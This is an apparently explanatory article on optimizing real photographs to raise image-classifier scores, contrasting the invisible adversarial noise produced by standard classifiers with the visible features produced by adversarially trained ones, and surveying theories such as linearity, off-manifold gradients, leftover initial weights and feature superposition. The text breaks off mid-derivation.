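# Adversarial noise and visible edits when a real image is optimized to excite a classifier

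## What happens when a real image is optimized to raise a classifier's score

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "iguana" or "school bus". Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its calculations, until the correct category usually gets the highest score. A researcher can use the same mathematics to adjust a picture's pixels instead, keeping the weights constant, so that a chosen score rises. When the starting picture is a real photograph, it is called the *seed image*, and the procedure is called *seeded image optimization*.

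The result depends heavily on how the classifier was trained. A *standard classifier* is trained only to label unaltered images correctly, and optimizing an image against it usually produces a photograph that looks untouched, or merely noisy, but scores far higher. A *robust classifier* is also trained so that small changes to the input change its output little. Optimizing an image against it produces a photograph in which people recognise features of the chosen category, such as fur or stripes.

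Security researchers use the edited image to attack the classifier, while interpretability researchers, who study how models arrive at their outputs, treat it as a candidate explanation. An *accentuation* is an edited image meant to visibly exaggerate what a feature of the model responds to in the seed image. An explanation is *faithful* if it shows what the model relies on, whether or not people find it convincing.

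### Scores, gradients and the update step

For the networks that matter most here, a colour photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels. To the network it is a list $x$ of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. From this list the network computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, also called a *logit*. A final operation, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

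The choice between logit and probability matters because the probability of "goldfish" can rise just because the other scores fall. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximized the logit for this reason. When they tried the probability instead, the images were less visually prominent.

The *input gradient* $g = \nabla_x S_c(x)$ is a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each number in the picture. Each slope gives the rate at which the score changes as that number changes. For a small alteration $\delta$,

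$$S_c(x + \delta) \approx S_c(x) + g \cdot \delta,$$

and among all alterations of the same small length, the one that points along $g$ raises this approximate score the most. The approximation holds only close to $x$. Gradient ascent therefore takes a short step along $g$, computes a new gradient at the new picture, and repeats.

The same ascent can raise the value of an *internal unit* instead of a class score. An internal unit is a single number that the network computes before the scores. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues raised units in the last layer before the scores. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) extends the target to any direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of its units.

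Nothing so far keeps the picture near the seed. Researchers often impose a *budget* $\varepsilon$, the largest allowed size of the change. The usual measure of size is the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes to all the values. The update step then becomes

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(x_t + \eta\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert_2}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is a projection. If the total change from the seed $x_0$ has a norm of at most $\varepsilon$, the projection leaves it alone. If the change has grown too long, the projection multiplies it by $\varepsilon / \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_2$, which keeps its direction and shrinks it back to the limit. Software also clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. The method goes by the name *projected gradient descent* (PGD) even when it climbs, since raising a score is the same as descending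 on its negative. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a variant that caps the change to each value separately and follows only the sign of each slope.

### What a budget looks like

A norm is easier to picture as a change in brightness. Screens usually show each colour value in 255 steps, or grey levels. If a change of norm $\varepsilon$ spreads evenly over the whole picture, each value moves by a root-mean-square average of $255\,\varepsilon/\sqrt{150{,}528}$ levels, or about two thirds of a level per unit of norm. The distances between photographs in the table below come from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023). The editing budgets come from *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) and *Are Perceptually-Aligned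 Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019). ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

| $\ell_2$ norm | Average change per value, in grey levels | Where this size comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Common budget when training robust ImageNet classifiers |
| 30 | 20 | Limit up to which Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random noise leaves human recognition intact |
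| 40 | 26 | Edits by Kaur and colleagues |
| 60 | 39 | Horse-to-zebra edits by Santurkar and colleagues |
| 130 | 85 | Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs |
| 300 | 197 | Loosest editing budget of Santurkar and colleagues |
| 388 | 255 | Every value flipped from one extreme to the other |

A budget of 300 hardly constrains the optimization, because it is large enough to replace one photograph with another. By contrast, a change of two grey levels spread over a whole photograph is very hard to see.

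The averages don't show where an image changes, because the norm doesn't depend on location. A norm of 3 is also enough to turn three black pixels white and leave everything else alone. A norm of 30 could turn 300 black pixels white, a patch of about 17 by 17, or shift a patch of about 35 by 35 by half the brightness range. Changes with the same norm can form a thin haze over the whole picture or something like an eye in one corner. Whether people can make sense of an edit therefore depends on its arrangement as well as its size, and the gradient determines the arrangement.

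### Standard and adversarial training

Training needs a *loss* $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a network with weights $\theta$ gives a low probability to the correct label $y$ of picture $x$. Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss over the data small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, puts a second optimization inside the first:

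$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is taken over small changes to each picture and the outer minimum over the weights, so the goal is to find weights that give the right label even after the worst small change. In practice, the computer alternates between the two. It runs a few PGD steps on each photograph in a training batch to raise the loss, then updates the weights using the altered photographs with their original labels. For ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues used seven steps of size 0.5 within a budget of 3.

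This kind of robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The robust version of ResNet-50, a widely used network design, labelled 57.90% of unaltered ImageNet test pictures correctly, against 76.13% for the standard version. The training covers only changes up to its budget. Larger edits can still change a robust classifier's scores a lot, which is why seeded optimization works on these classifiers.

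*Randomized smoothing* is another way to make a classifier robust. It averages the network's scores over many copies of a picture, each with fresh random noise added.

Adversarial training is still a normal tool, and two recent papers choose adversarially trained classifiers for their gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses adversarial training to get a classifier whose gradients can steer generated images towards a class. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to build counterfactual explanations, which are altered inputs that show what would have changed the model's answer.

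### What the ascent produces

Plain gradient ascent on an image's pixels, using a standard classifier, produces invisible noise early in the run. People often say this of gradient ascent in general, which is only roughly true.

In that early part, the ascent succeeds almost at once. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a "hardly perceptible" change could make a network misclassify an image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such changes as small but intentionally worst-case, which distinguishes them from random noise of the same size. A small change to an image, chosen to strongly alter a model's output, is usually called an *adversarial perturbation*. The definition has barely changed since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*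 (2026) still starts from two pictures that look identical to the eye but get different labels.

Engstrom and colleagues attacked both of their ImageNet networks with 20-step PGD and a budget of 3, about two grey levels per value. The attack reduced the standard network's accuracy from 76.13% to 0.13%, while the robust network still labelled 35.16% of the pictures correctly. This attack pushed pictures away from their correct label. Pushing them toward a chosen label uses the same update step with a different objective.

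A tight budget only partly explains why the change stays hidden. When the same researchers maximized internal units, they set the budget at 1,000, more than the greatest possible distance between two images, and ran the ascent for 200 steps. Many of the standard network's results still resembled the seed, while others contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out.

Optimizing an image towards a class for longer makes the change visible, but not recognizable as that class. Kaur and colleagues pushed photographs towards target classes on a standard network until the change reached a norm of 40, an average of 26 grey levels. The results looked like grainy versions of the originals, with no visible trace of the target class.

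A third kind of result appears when the researcher adds an *image prior*, meaning anything in the optimization, other than the model's score, that favours natural-looking images. One common prior is *augmentation*, in which the program randomly crops the picture or adds noise to it at every step, so that an edit has to raise the score across many versions of the picture. Another is to optimize the picture's frequencies (the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the picture) instead of its pixels, which makes it possible to limit fine grain. With such priors but nothing tying the result to the seed, a standard classifier yields hallucinations that spread over the entire photograph. They resemble the output of DeepDream, a 2015 Google technique known for filling pictures with eyes and animal faces. *Feature Accentuation* reports that too strong a tie produces an image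 with no visible change. Its own method works between those extremes and aims for readable edits from standard classifiers.

None of this machinery is necessary on a robust classifier. Plain ascent on the pixels, with no image prior, draws recognisable parts of the target. Santurkar and colleagues used it on adversarially trained networks to produce pictures that resemble the target class, and Kaur and colleagues produced similar ones with smoothed networks. In many of these edits, the features may be scattered across the picture without forming one coherent animal or object.

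Researchers say that such classifiers have *perceptually aligned gradients*, meaning that people can recognise features of the target class when they view the input gradients or change an image by following them. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites evidence that robust models tend to have aligned gradients and that training a model directly for aligned gradients can make it more robust.

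Researchers often explain these results geometrically. Almost none of the possible settings of an image's 150,528 numbers look like a photograph. The explanation usually assumes that natural images lie near a much lower-dimensional set, the *image manifold*. On-manifold changes run along this set towards other plausible images, while off-manifold changes run at right angles to it, towards pictures that no camera would take. In these terms, a standard classifier's gradient points largely off the manifold, and a robust classifier's gradient points largely along it. This explanation still needs a supporting argument, since nobody can inspect the manifold directly.

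### What an accentuation might be evidence for

Suppose that optimizing a photograph of a horse to raise its "zebra" score adds stripes. A viewer could take the result to support any of three claims: that the edit raises the score, that the model relies on stripes when it classifies natural images, or that the original photograph already contained something stripe-like. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

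Running the edited picture through the model shows whether the edit raises the score. It nearly always does, because the optimization is designed to raise the score. Both invisible noise and the stripes can raise it.

Whether a model relies on a feature depends on how it classifies images that nobody has optimized. The model might recognise zebras in ordinary photographs mainly by the grass behind them, and still give a higher score when stripes appear. Evidence that it relies on stripes must therefore come from natural images, such as a drop in the score when someone removes the stripes from real zebras and changes nothing else. A model can also rely on patterns that no viewer would notice. A *non-robust feature* is a pattern in the data that predicts the label, but a small perturbation can reverse its link to the label. If standard classifiers use such features, an edit that looks like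 noise could accurately show what the model responds to, and be a poor explanation only because people cannot read it.

A large visible change is weak evidence that the target feature was present in the seed image. *Feature Accentuation* started from a photograph of an iguana and raised the scores that the iguana had suppressed most, including "school bus". The edits changed the picture substantially, and an observer could easily have concluded that the model had detected something bus-like in the animal, though it had not. The opposite error is also possible, because a picture that already shows the target feature in full may hardly change during optimization if no similar image scores higher.

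Image priors make it even harder to judge which features a classifier relies on. Engstrom and colleagues point out that when an optimization includes information about what makes pictures look appealing, it is difficult to separate the model's contribution from that of the added information. They drop the priors and use a robust classifier instead, but this changes the model under study. If optimizing an image with a robust network adds stripes, that is evidence about the robust network, and a standard network of the same design may distinguish zebras from horses in some other way.

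## Theory: why a standard classifier's gradient points to noise

A theory of the noise has to explain why a change too faint to see can greatly raise a standard classifier's score, and why that change doesn't look like the target class. Most proposed explanations account for one of these facts better than the other.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Its score is $w \cdot x$, so a change $\eta$ to the picture changes the score by $w \cdot \eta$. If no value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the score rises most when every value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the gain is

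$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

The limit on each value stays the same however many values there are, but the gain grows with $n$.

Suppose a photograph has 150,528 values, every weight has a size of 0.01, and every value moves by 1/255, which is one grey level. If all the moves match the signs of the weights, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the other logits stay fixed, this multiplies the odds of the class by about 365. If the moves have random signs instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical total then grows only with the square root of the number of values, and is 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015. Both changes have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.5 and would look equally faint, but the matched signs change the score 388 times as much as random signs typically do.

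Goodfellow's group tested the idea on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale digits. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could move by a quarter of the brightness range. For this model, the worst perturbation is exactly the pattern of the weights' signs. People can't readily see how that pattern relates to 3s and 7s, so a perturbation can be unreadable even without a deep network.

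For deep networks, the argument also assumes that the network is almost linear near the photograph. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the assumption on networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, but its slope can change between them. The adversarial direction crossed more of these regions than a random direction did, and the paper concluded that this falsifies the assumption. That conclusion is too strong, because the number of regions shows how often the slope changes but not by how much, and a network whose slope changes often but only slightly can still be almost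 linear.

A bigger gap is that the linear argument explains why a tiny change can work, but not why the weights look like noise, which it assumes. The gain $\varepsilon m n$ depends on the sizes of the weights, not their arrangement. If the weights formed a picture of zebra stripes, the same arithmetic would produce a perturbation of faint stripes.

The number of inputs alone does not explain the vulnerability either. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), the linear view predicts that the effect gets worse as the input dimension increases. But copying each pixel of every digit into a block of four, while keeping the weights the same size, quadruples both the perturbation's effect and the difference in score between an ordinary 3 and an ordinary 7. A classifier is vulnerable because its score responds more steeply to the aligned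 pattern than to the differences between natural images, and the linear argument does not explain why.

### Gradients at right angles to the image manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for the reason in the data. They argue that if the loss is the same for all natural images near a photograph $x$, the direction that increases it fastest leads off the image manifold at a right angle, just as the steepest way up a hill crosses the contour lines at right angles.

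The proof is short. Let $g$ be the expected loss, and let $x'$ be another natural image close to $x$ with the same loss. By the mean value theorem, some point $\tilde{x}$ on the straight line between them satisfies

$$0 = g(x') - g(x) = \nabla g(\tilde{x}) \cdot (x' - x).$$

As $x'$ approaches $x$, so does $\tilde{x}$, and the difference $x' - x$ lines up with a direction along the manifold. In the limit, $\nabla g(x)$ is perpendicular to every such direction. The assumption of a nearly constant loss is plausible for a well-trained classifier, because standard training brings the loss close to zero on natural images.

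Stutz and colleagues tested the argument on a manifold they knew exactly. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and distortions, so they could compute the valid letter image nearest to any adversarial example. The nearest valid image was almost always the original test image. If the perturbation had moved the image along the manifold, the nearest valid image would have been a different one. They found the same pattern on real handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

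The argument gives the direction of the gradient but not its size. A classifier with the same output for every picture would satisfy the assumption and have no gradient. The argument is also about the loss, whereas an accentuation usually raises the score of a chosen class. The loss on a horse photograph stays low for a wide range of "zebra" scores as long as the "horse" score is much higher. The "zebra" score can therefore vary along the manifold, and its gradient can have a component along it.

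In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed a reason why a classifier's gradient is large at right angles to the image manifold. In their account, training first brings the decision boundary, the set of pictures at which two classes tie, close to the whole manifold. Training then bends the boundary into shallow dimples so that the boundary passes each training image on the correct side. A steeper gradient at right angles to the manifold allows shallower dimples, which makes the boundary easier to learn. The boundary would then lie very close to every photograph, in a direction where there are no natural images.

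Their evidence for the two phases is mixed. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and measured the average distance from the test images to the boundary. This distance fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. But it was already small before training began, so part of the closeness comes from the high dimension of the input.

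### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the off-manifold gradient is large in a simplified case. Their network has $m$ hidden units and a single output, whose sign gives the class:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x)$$

Training changes only the first-layer weights $w_i$, while each $u_i$ stays at $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. The input has $d$ values, but all the training data lie in a subspace $P$ that leaves $\ell$ directions unused.

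The weights $w_i$ affect the output only through the product $w_i \cdot x$, so each training update to $w_i$ is a weighted sum of training inputs. The training inputs all lie in $P$, so every update does too. The part of $w_i$ at right angles to $P$ therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training. Standard initialization draws each weight with variance $1/d$, which gives that part a squared length of about $\ell/d$.

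At a data point $x_0$, the input gradient is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the $k$ active units, those whose input is positive. Its part outside $P$ is thus a sum of leftover random vectors. Melamed and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the length of this part is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

If half the units are active and 90% of the directions are unused, the bound is about 0.47, whatever the size of the image. An image with $d$ values, all around 1, has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, or 388 for a photograph with 150,528 values. The network's output on the training points closest to the boundary grows far more slowly, as a power of $\log d$. A change much shorter than the image could therefore cancel the output.

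A steep slope doesn't guarantee that the class will flip, so a second theorem constructs a perturbation that does flip it. The perturbation has the same direction for every image and varies only in length. The proof requires many more unused directions than hidden units. The direction it constructs also isn't the gradient, so steepest ascent could follow another path.

The weakness comes from leftover starting values, so making those values smaller removes it. If the weights start with a standard deviation of $1/(d\sqrt{2})$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d}$, the gradient outside $P$ has length at most $1/\sqrt{d}$, and an adversarial perturbation there would have to be about as long as the image itself. $\ell_2$ regularization, which penalizes the squared size of the weights, has the same effect more gradually. With step size $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, each training step multiplies the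 leftover part by $1 - \eta\lambda$, and the data do not increase it again. For a 784-pixel image and $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$, reaching the same bound takes about 37,000 steps. In experiments with a three-layer network, smaller starting weights increased the distance to adversarial examples outside the data subspace but barely changed the distance to those within it.

In this model, the noise comes from random initial weights that training left unchanged, so it carries no information about what the network learned. That can't be the whole explanation for real classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues found that networks with different designs and training data often misclassify the same adversarial example, whereas leftover weights from independent random starts would point in unrelated directions. Real photographs also don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions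 contain 95% of the variance, but training can still change the weights in the other directions because they contain the remaining 5%. Melamed's group left curved manifolds as an open problem.

### Features that share directions

Another proposal is that attacks exploit overlap between the features a network stores. A layer with 100 units has room for only 100 mutually perpendicular directions. To represent more features than that, the network must store some in overlapping directions, an arrangement called *superposition*. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, which researchers call *interference*. Natural images activate few features at a time, so the interference usually stays small. An attack can activate many features slightly, with signs chosen so that the interference adds up.

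Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and an attack changes each of them by 0.05 in whichever direction raises the target's reading. The reading rises by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 5. The attack's total change has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.6, and a change of the same size to the target feature alone would raise its reading by only 1.6. The linear argument adds up many small changes in the same way, but over pixels instead of stored features.

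Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggested that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more features the network packed into each dimension. The correlation between this packing and vulnerability to an attack calculated from the known weights was about 0.99, except that vulnerability dropped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing, and in one pair of models they compared, average interference was about twice as high in the standard model as in the robust one.

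Their evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in a real network. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. On ResNet18, a small image classifier, these reconstructed the activity of robust versions more accurately, as expected if robust networks had less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features than clean ones, 351 versus 126 in the last stage. But a sparse autoencoder could do better on robust networks for other reasons, and a count of active features doesn't show that interference activated them.

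Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more exact prediction. Their toy network compresses evidence for $k$ classes into $m$ dimensions with a matrix $W_e$ and then reads out each class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. The best small perturbation for turning class $a$ into class $b$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_b - w_a).$$

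The perturbation therefore alters the evidence for every class whose stored direction overlaps with $w_b - w_a$, including classes unrelated to $a$ or $b$. The perturbations PGD found matched the formula with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The toy model also explains why attacks transfer between networks. When correlations in the data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

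Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image patch by patch, with a narrow layer before the class scores. In one example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but a layer that narrow reduced the network's accuracy to 58.7%. With ten dimensions for ten classes, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They calculated these correlations from successful attacks, so the network remained vulnerable even when it had room for every class. They therefore claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

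Their test covers only the final class directions. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the analysis of deep networks measures correlations and doesn't apply the formula to features recovered from intermediate layers.

Superposition does offer a reason for the noisy appearance. According to Gorton and Lewis, an attack changes many features whose only connection to the target is that they share directions with it. Even if each feature were recognizable on its own, such as fur or a wheel rim, thousands of them added together at low strength would look like noise. This noise would then depend on what the network had learned, unlike the noise in the two-layer theorem, which is left over from the starting values. It could also contain non-robust features.

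Regularization also has different effects in the two accounts. In the theorem, an $\ell_2$ penalty shrinks the unused weights and makes the network harder to attack. Stevinson's group found that a stronger $\ell_2$ penalty made a vision transformer use fewer dimensions, and that attacks on it then followed the interference pattern more closely. The findings are compatible because the first is about input directions without data and the second is about how tightly the network packs its classes. But they mean that results from the two-layer model may not carry over to a deep classifier.

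### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues showed that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, so a classifier can fail even on natural images. They used a *generative model*, a network that turns a short code into an image, and searched for small changes to the code instead of the pixels. The search was harder than an ordinary attack, but it succeeded, and it made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Classifiers that made fewer mistakes on ordinary test images were also harder to fool in this way, so the researchers regard these examples as ordinary classification errors found by search.

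*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) claims that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, but its results with generative models only partly support this. On standard classifiers, the on-manifold attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 3.41%, against 5.39% for ordinary PGD. PGD reduced accuracy further on MNIST (3.92% against 10.74%) and slightly further on ImageNet (0.00% against 0.26%). The comparison is also uneven, because the on-manifold attack limited how much the latent code could change but not how much the pixels could.

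Their other experiment confined the perturbation either to the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most or to the 500 in which they vary least, with the same pixel budget in both cases. A standard network's accuracy fell from 92.14% to 12% in the first case and 22% in the second. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a classifier is vulnerable only in directions in which natural images barely vary. It is weaker evidence about the manifold of natural images, because a flat 500-dimensional subspace also contains many patterns that never occur in photographs.

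Xiao and colleagues also analysed a mathematical model in which the images of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution and the loss measures how improbable an image is. In a direction where images have variance $v$, a step of length $s$ away from the average image adds $s^2/2v$ to the loss. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore adds a hundred times as much loss for the same step, so an unrestricted attack favours directions in which images barely vary. Contrary to this model, the high-variance directions did more damage in the CIFAR-10 experiment. This may be because an ordinary classifier's loss measures errors in the label, not how improbable the image is.

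The on-manifold examples undermine the assumption behind the perpendicular-gradient argument. If a classifier makes errors on natural-looking images, its loss must vary along the manifold, so its gradient there must have some component along it.

### Why the ascent stops at noise

A standard classifier can respond to visible features and still have a gradient that looks like noise, because the gradient points in the direction that raises the score most per unit of pixel change. Suppose that at some photograph the score rises by 4 points per unit of norm along a noise pattern, and by 0.2 points per unit along a visible change such as adding stripes. Raising the score by 6 points then takes a change of norm 1.5 with the noise alone, or 30 with the stripes alone.

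A gradient step combines noise and stripes in proportion to their slopes, so it contains 20 units of noise for every unit of stripes. By the time the score has risen by 6 points, the stripes have a norm of about 0.075, an average of a twentieth of a grey level. If the ratio stayed the same up to a norm of 40, the budget Kaur and colleagues used, the stripes would still average only 1.3 grey levels, beneath about 26 levels of noise. A real network's slopes change during the ascent, but the estimate agrees with the grainy photographs they obtained.

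Shamir and colleagues approximated the image manifold with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and used it to split each PGD perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it. The part along the manifold was small but readable when amplified. In an attack that turned an 8 into a 2, it began to open the loops of the 8, and in one that turned a plane into a ship, it coloured the ground blue like the sea. The noisy part alone almost flipped the class, while the part along the manifold barely changed the scores on its own. Attacks confined entirely to the manifold produced visible changes on small images but needed a much larger norm. On ImageNet photographs, even these attacks usually ended before the picture had changed noticeably.

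The gradient is therefore a poor guide to how much a classifier relies on visible features in ordinary photographs. In the example above, natural photographs often differ by stripes with a norm of 60, which would add 12 points to the score if the slope held. They differ far less along the noise pattern, so the pattern contributes little to their scores even though its slope is 20 times as steep.

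## Theory: why a robust classifier's gradient points to visible features

If robust training mainly removes the gradient's large component along noise directions, the visible component that was already there makes up most of the edit, so the training doesn't have to add anything visible to the gradient.

### How the two slopes shape the edit

Suppose a standard classifier's gradient has a visible part of length 1 and a perpendicular, invisible part of length 10. The gradient's length is $\sqrt{1^2 + 10^2} \approx 10.05$. If the slopes stay constant, gaining 5 points of score takes a step of 5/10.05, or about 0.50, along the gradient. The visible part of that step is only about 0.05.

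Now suppose robust training cuts the invisible part to 0.5 and leaves the visible part at 1. The gradient's length falls to about 1.12, so the same gain takes a step of about 4.5, of which 4.0 is visible. For a gain $G$, a visible slope $v$ and an invisible slope $h$, the visible movement is

$$\frac{G}{\sqrt{v^2 + h^2}} \times \frac{v}{\sqrt{v^2 + h^2}} = \frac{G\,v}{v^2 + h^2}.$$

The left factor is the length of the step, and the other is the step's visible share. Each grows about ninefold in the example, so the visible movement grows about 80-fold. The edit becomes readable both because its direction changes and because it must be larger.

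If the researcher fixes the size of the edit instead of the gain in score, only the change in the gradient's direction matters. At a norm of 40, as in the edits by Kaur and colleagues, the visible part of the edit would have a norm of about 4 for the standard classifier and 36 for the robust one.

The assumption that slopes are constant is less likely to hold over a step of 4.5 than over one of 0.5. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) offers some support for the assumption, because it found that robust training reduced normalized curvature, a measure of how quickly the gradient changes, by a factor of more than 1,000.

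### Off-manifold robustness and aligned gradients

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) formalizes this idea. At each image $x$, the *tangent space* contains the directions that run along the image manifold. A matrix $P_x$ projects any change to the image onto this space, and $P_x^\perp = I - P_x$ gives the off-manifold remainder.

Let $f$ be one of the classifier's outputs and $u$ a random change to the picture, with off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}} = P_x^\perp u$. The classifier has *relative off-manifold robustness* at level $\rho_1$ if

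$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho_1.$$

The numerator is the average squared change in the output under only the off-manifold part of the noise, and the denominator is the same average under the full noise. A low ratio means that off-manifold noise changes the output much less than the full noise does.

*On-manifold gradient alignment* at level $\rho_2$ means that

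$$\frac{\lVert \nabla f(x) - P_x \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2} \le \rho_2,$$

so at most a share $\rho_2$ of the gradient's squared length lies off the manifold. If the visible part in the worked example is the on-manifold part, robust training lowers this share from 0.99 to 0.2.

The two properties are equivalent when the noise is small. Write $g$ for the gradient at $x$, and give each value of $u$ independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. To first order, $f(x+u) - f(x) \approx g \cdot u$, and therefore

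$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g \cdot u)^2\big] = g^\top\, \mathbb{E}[u u^\top]\, g = \sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2.$$

For the off-manifold part, $g \cdot P_x^\perp u = (P_x^\perp g) \cdot u$, so the same calculation gives $\sigma^2 \lVert P_x^\perp g \rVert^2$. Dividing this by the first result gives the alignment ratio, $\lVert P_x^\perp g \rVert^2 / \lVert g \rVert^2$. The approximation becomes exact as $\sigma$ goes to zero. For larger noise, the manifold's curvature also matters, because a long step off the manifold can meet it again elsewhere.

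The threshold is hard to meet because off-manifold directions far outnumber on-manifold ones. For CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space within the 3,072-dimensional image space. A gradient in a random direction would have about 96% of its squared length outside that tangent space. For that share to fall to half, the typical slope along an on-manifold direction must be nearly five times the typical slope along an off-manifold one.

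The theorem translates a property stated in terms of noise into one stated in terms of gradients. It doesn't show that robust classifiers have either property, or that an on-manifold gradient looks like the target class.

### What an ideal classifier's gradient contains

Changing an image's background also moves it along the manifold, so an on-manifold gradient could change the field behind a horse without changing the horse. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a *signal*, which carries information about the label, and a *distractor*, which has the same distribution whatever the label. If cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. Formally, a binary mask $m(x)$ selects the fewest pixels that leave the rest statistically independent of the label. The selected pixels are the signal, and the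 *signal manifold* consists of the signal parts alone.

Their second theorem is about the *Bayes optimal classifier*, the best classifier anyone could build with full knowledge of how pictures and labels arise. It states that this classifier's input gradients lie on the signal manifold. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives $p(i \mid x) = p(x \mid i) / \sum_j p(x \mid j)$. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

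$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid j).$$

Every gradient on the right-hand side runs along the data manifold, so their combination does too. The distractor contributes the same vector $d$ to each gradient. Because the probabilities $p(j \mid x)$ add up to 1, its total contribution is $d - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, d = 0$.

The result is easier to picture with a formula that Srinivas and colleagues use for measuring gradients. The probabilities need values off the manifold as well, so they work with data to which a little noise has been added. Let $D_j(x)$ be the average clean picture that could lie behind the noisy picture $x$ if its class is $j$. Then $\nabla \log p(x \mid j) = (D_j(x) - x)/\sigma^2$, and substituting this into the equation above gives

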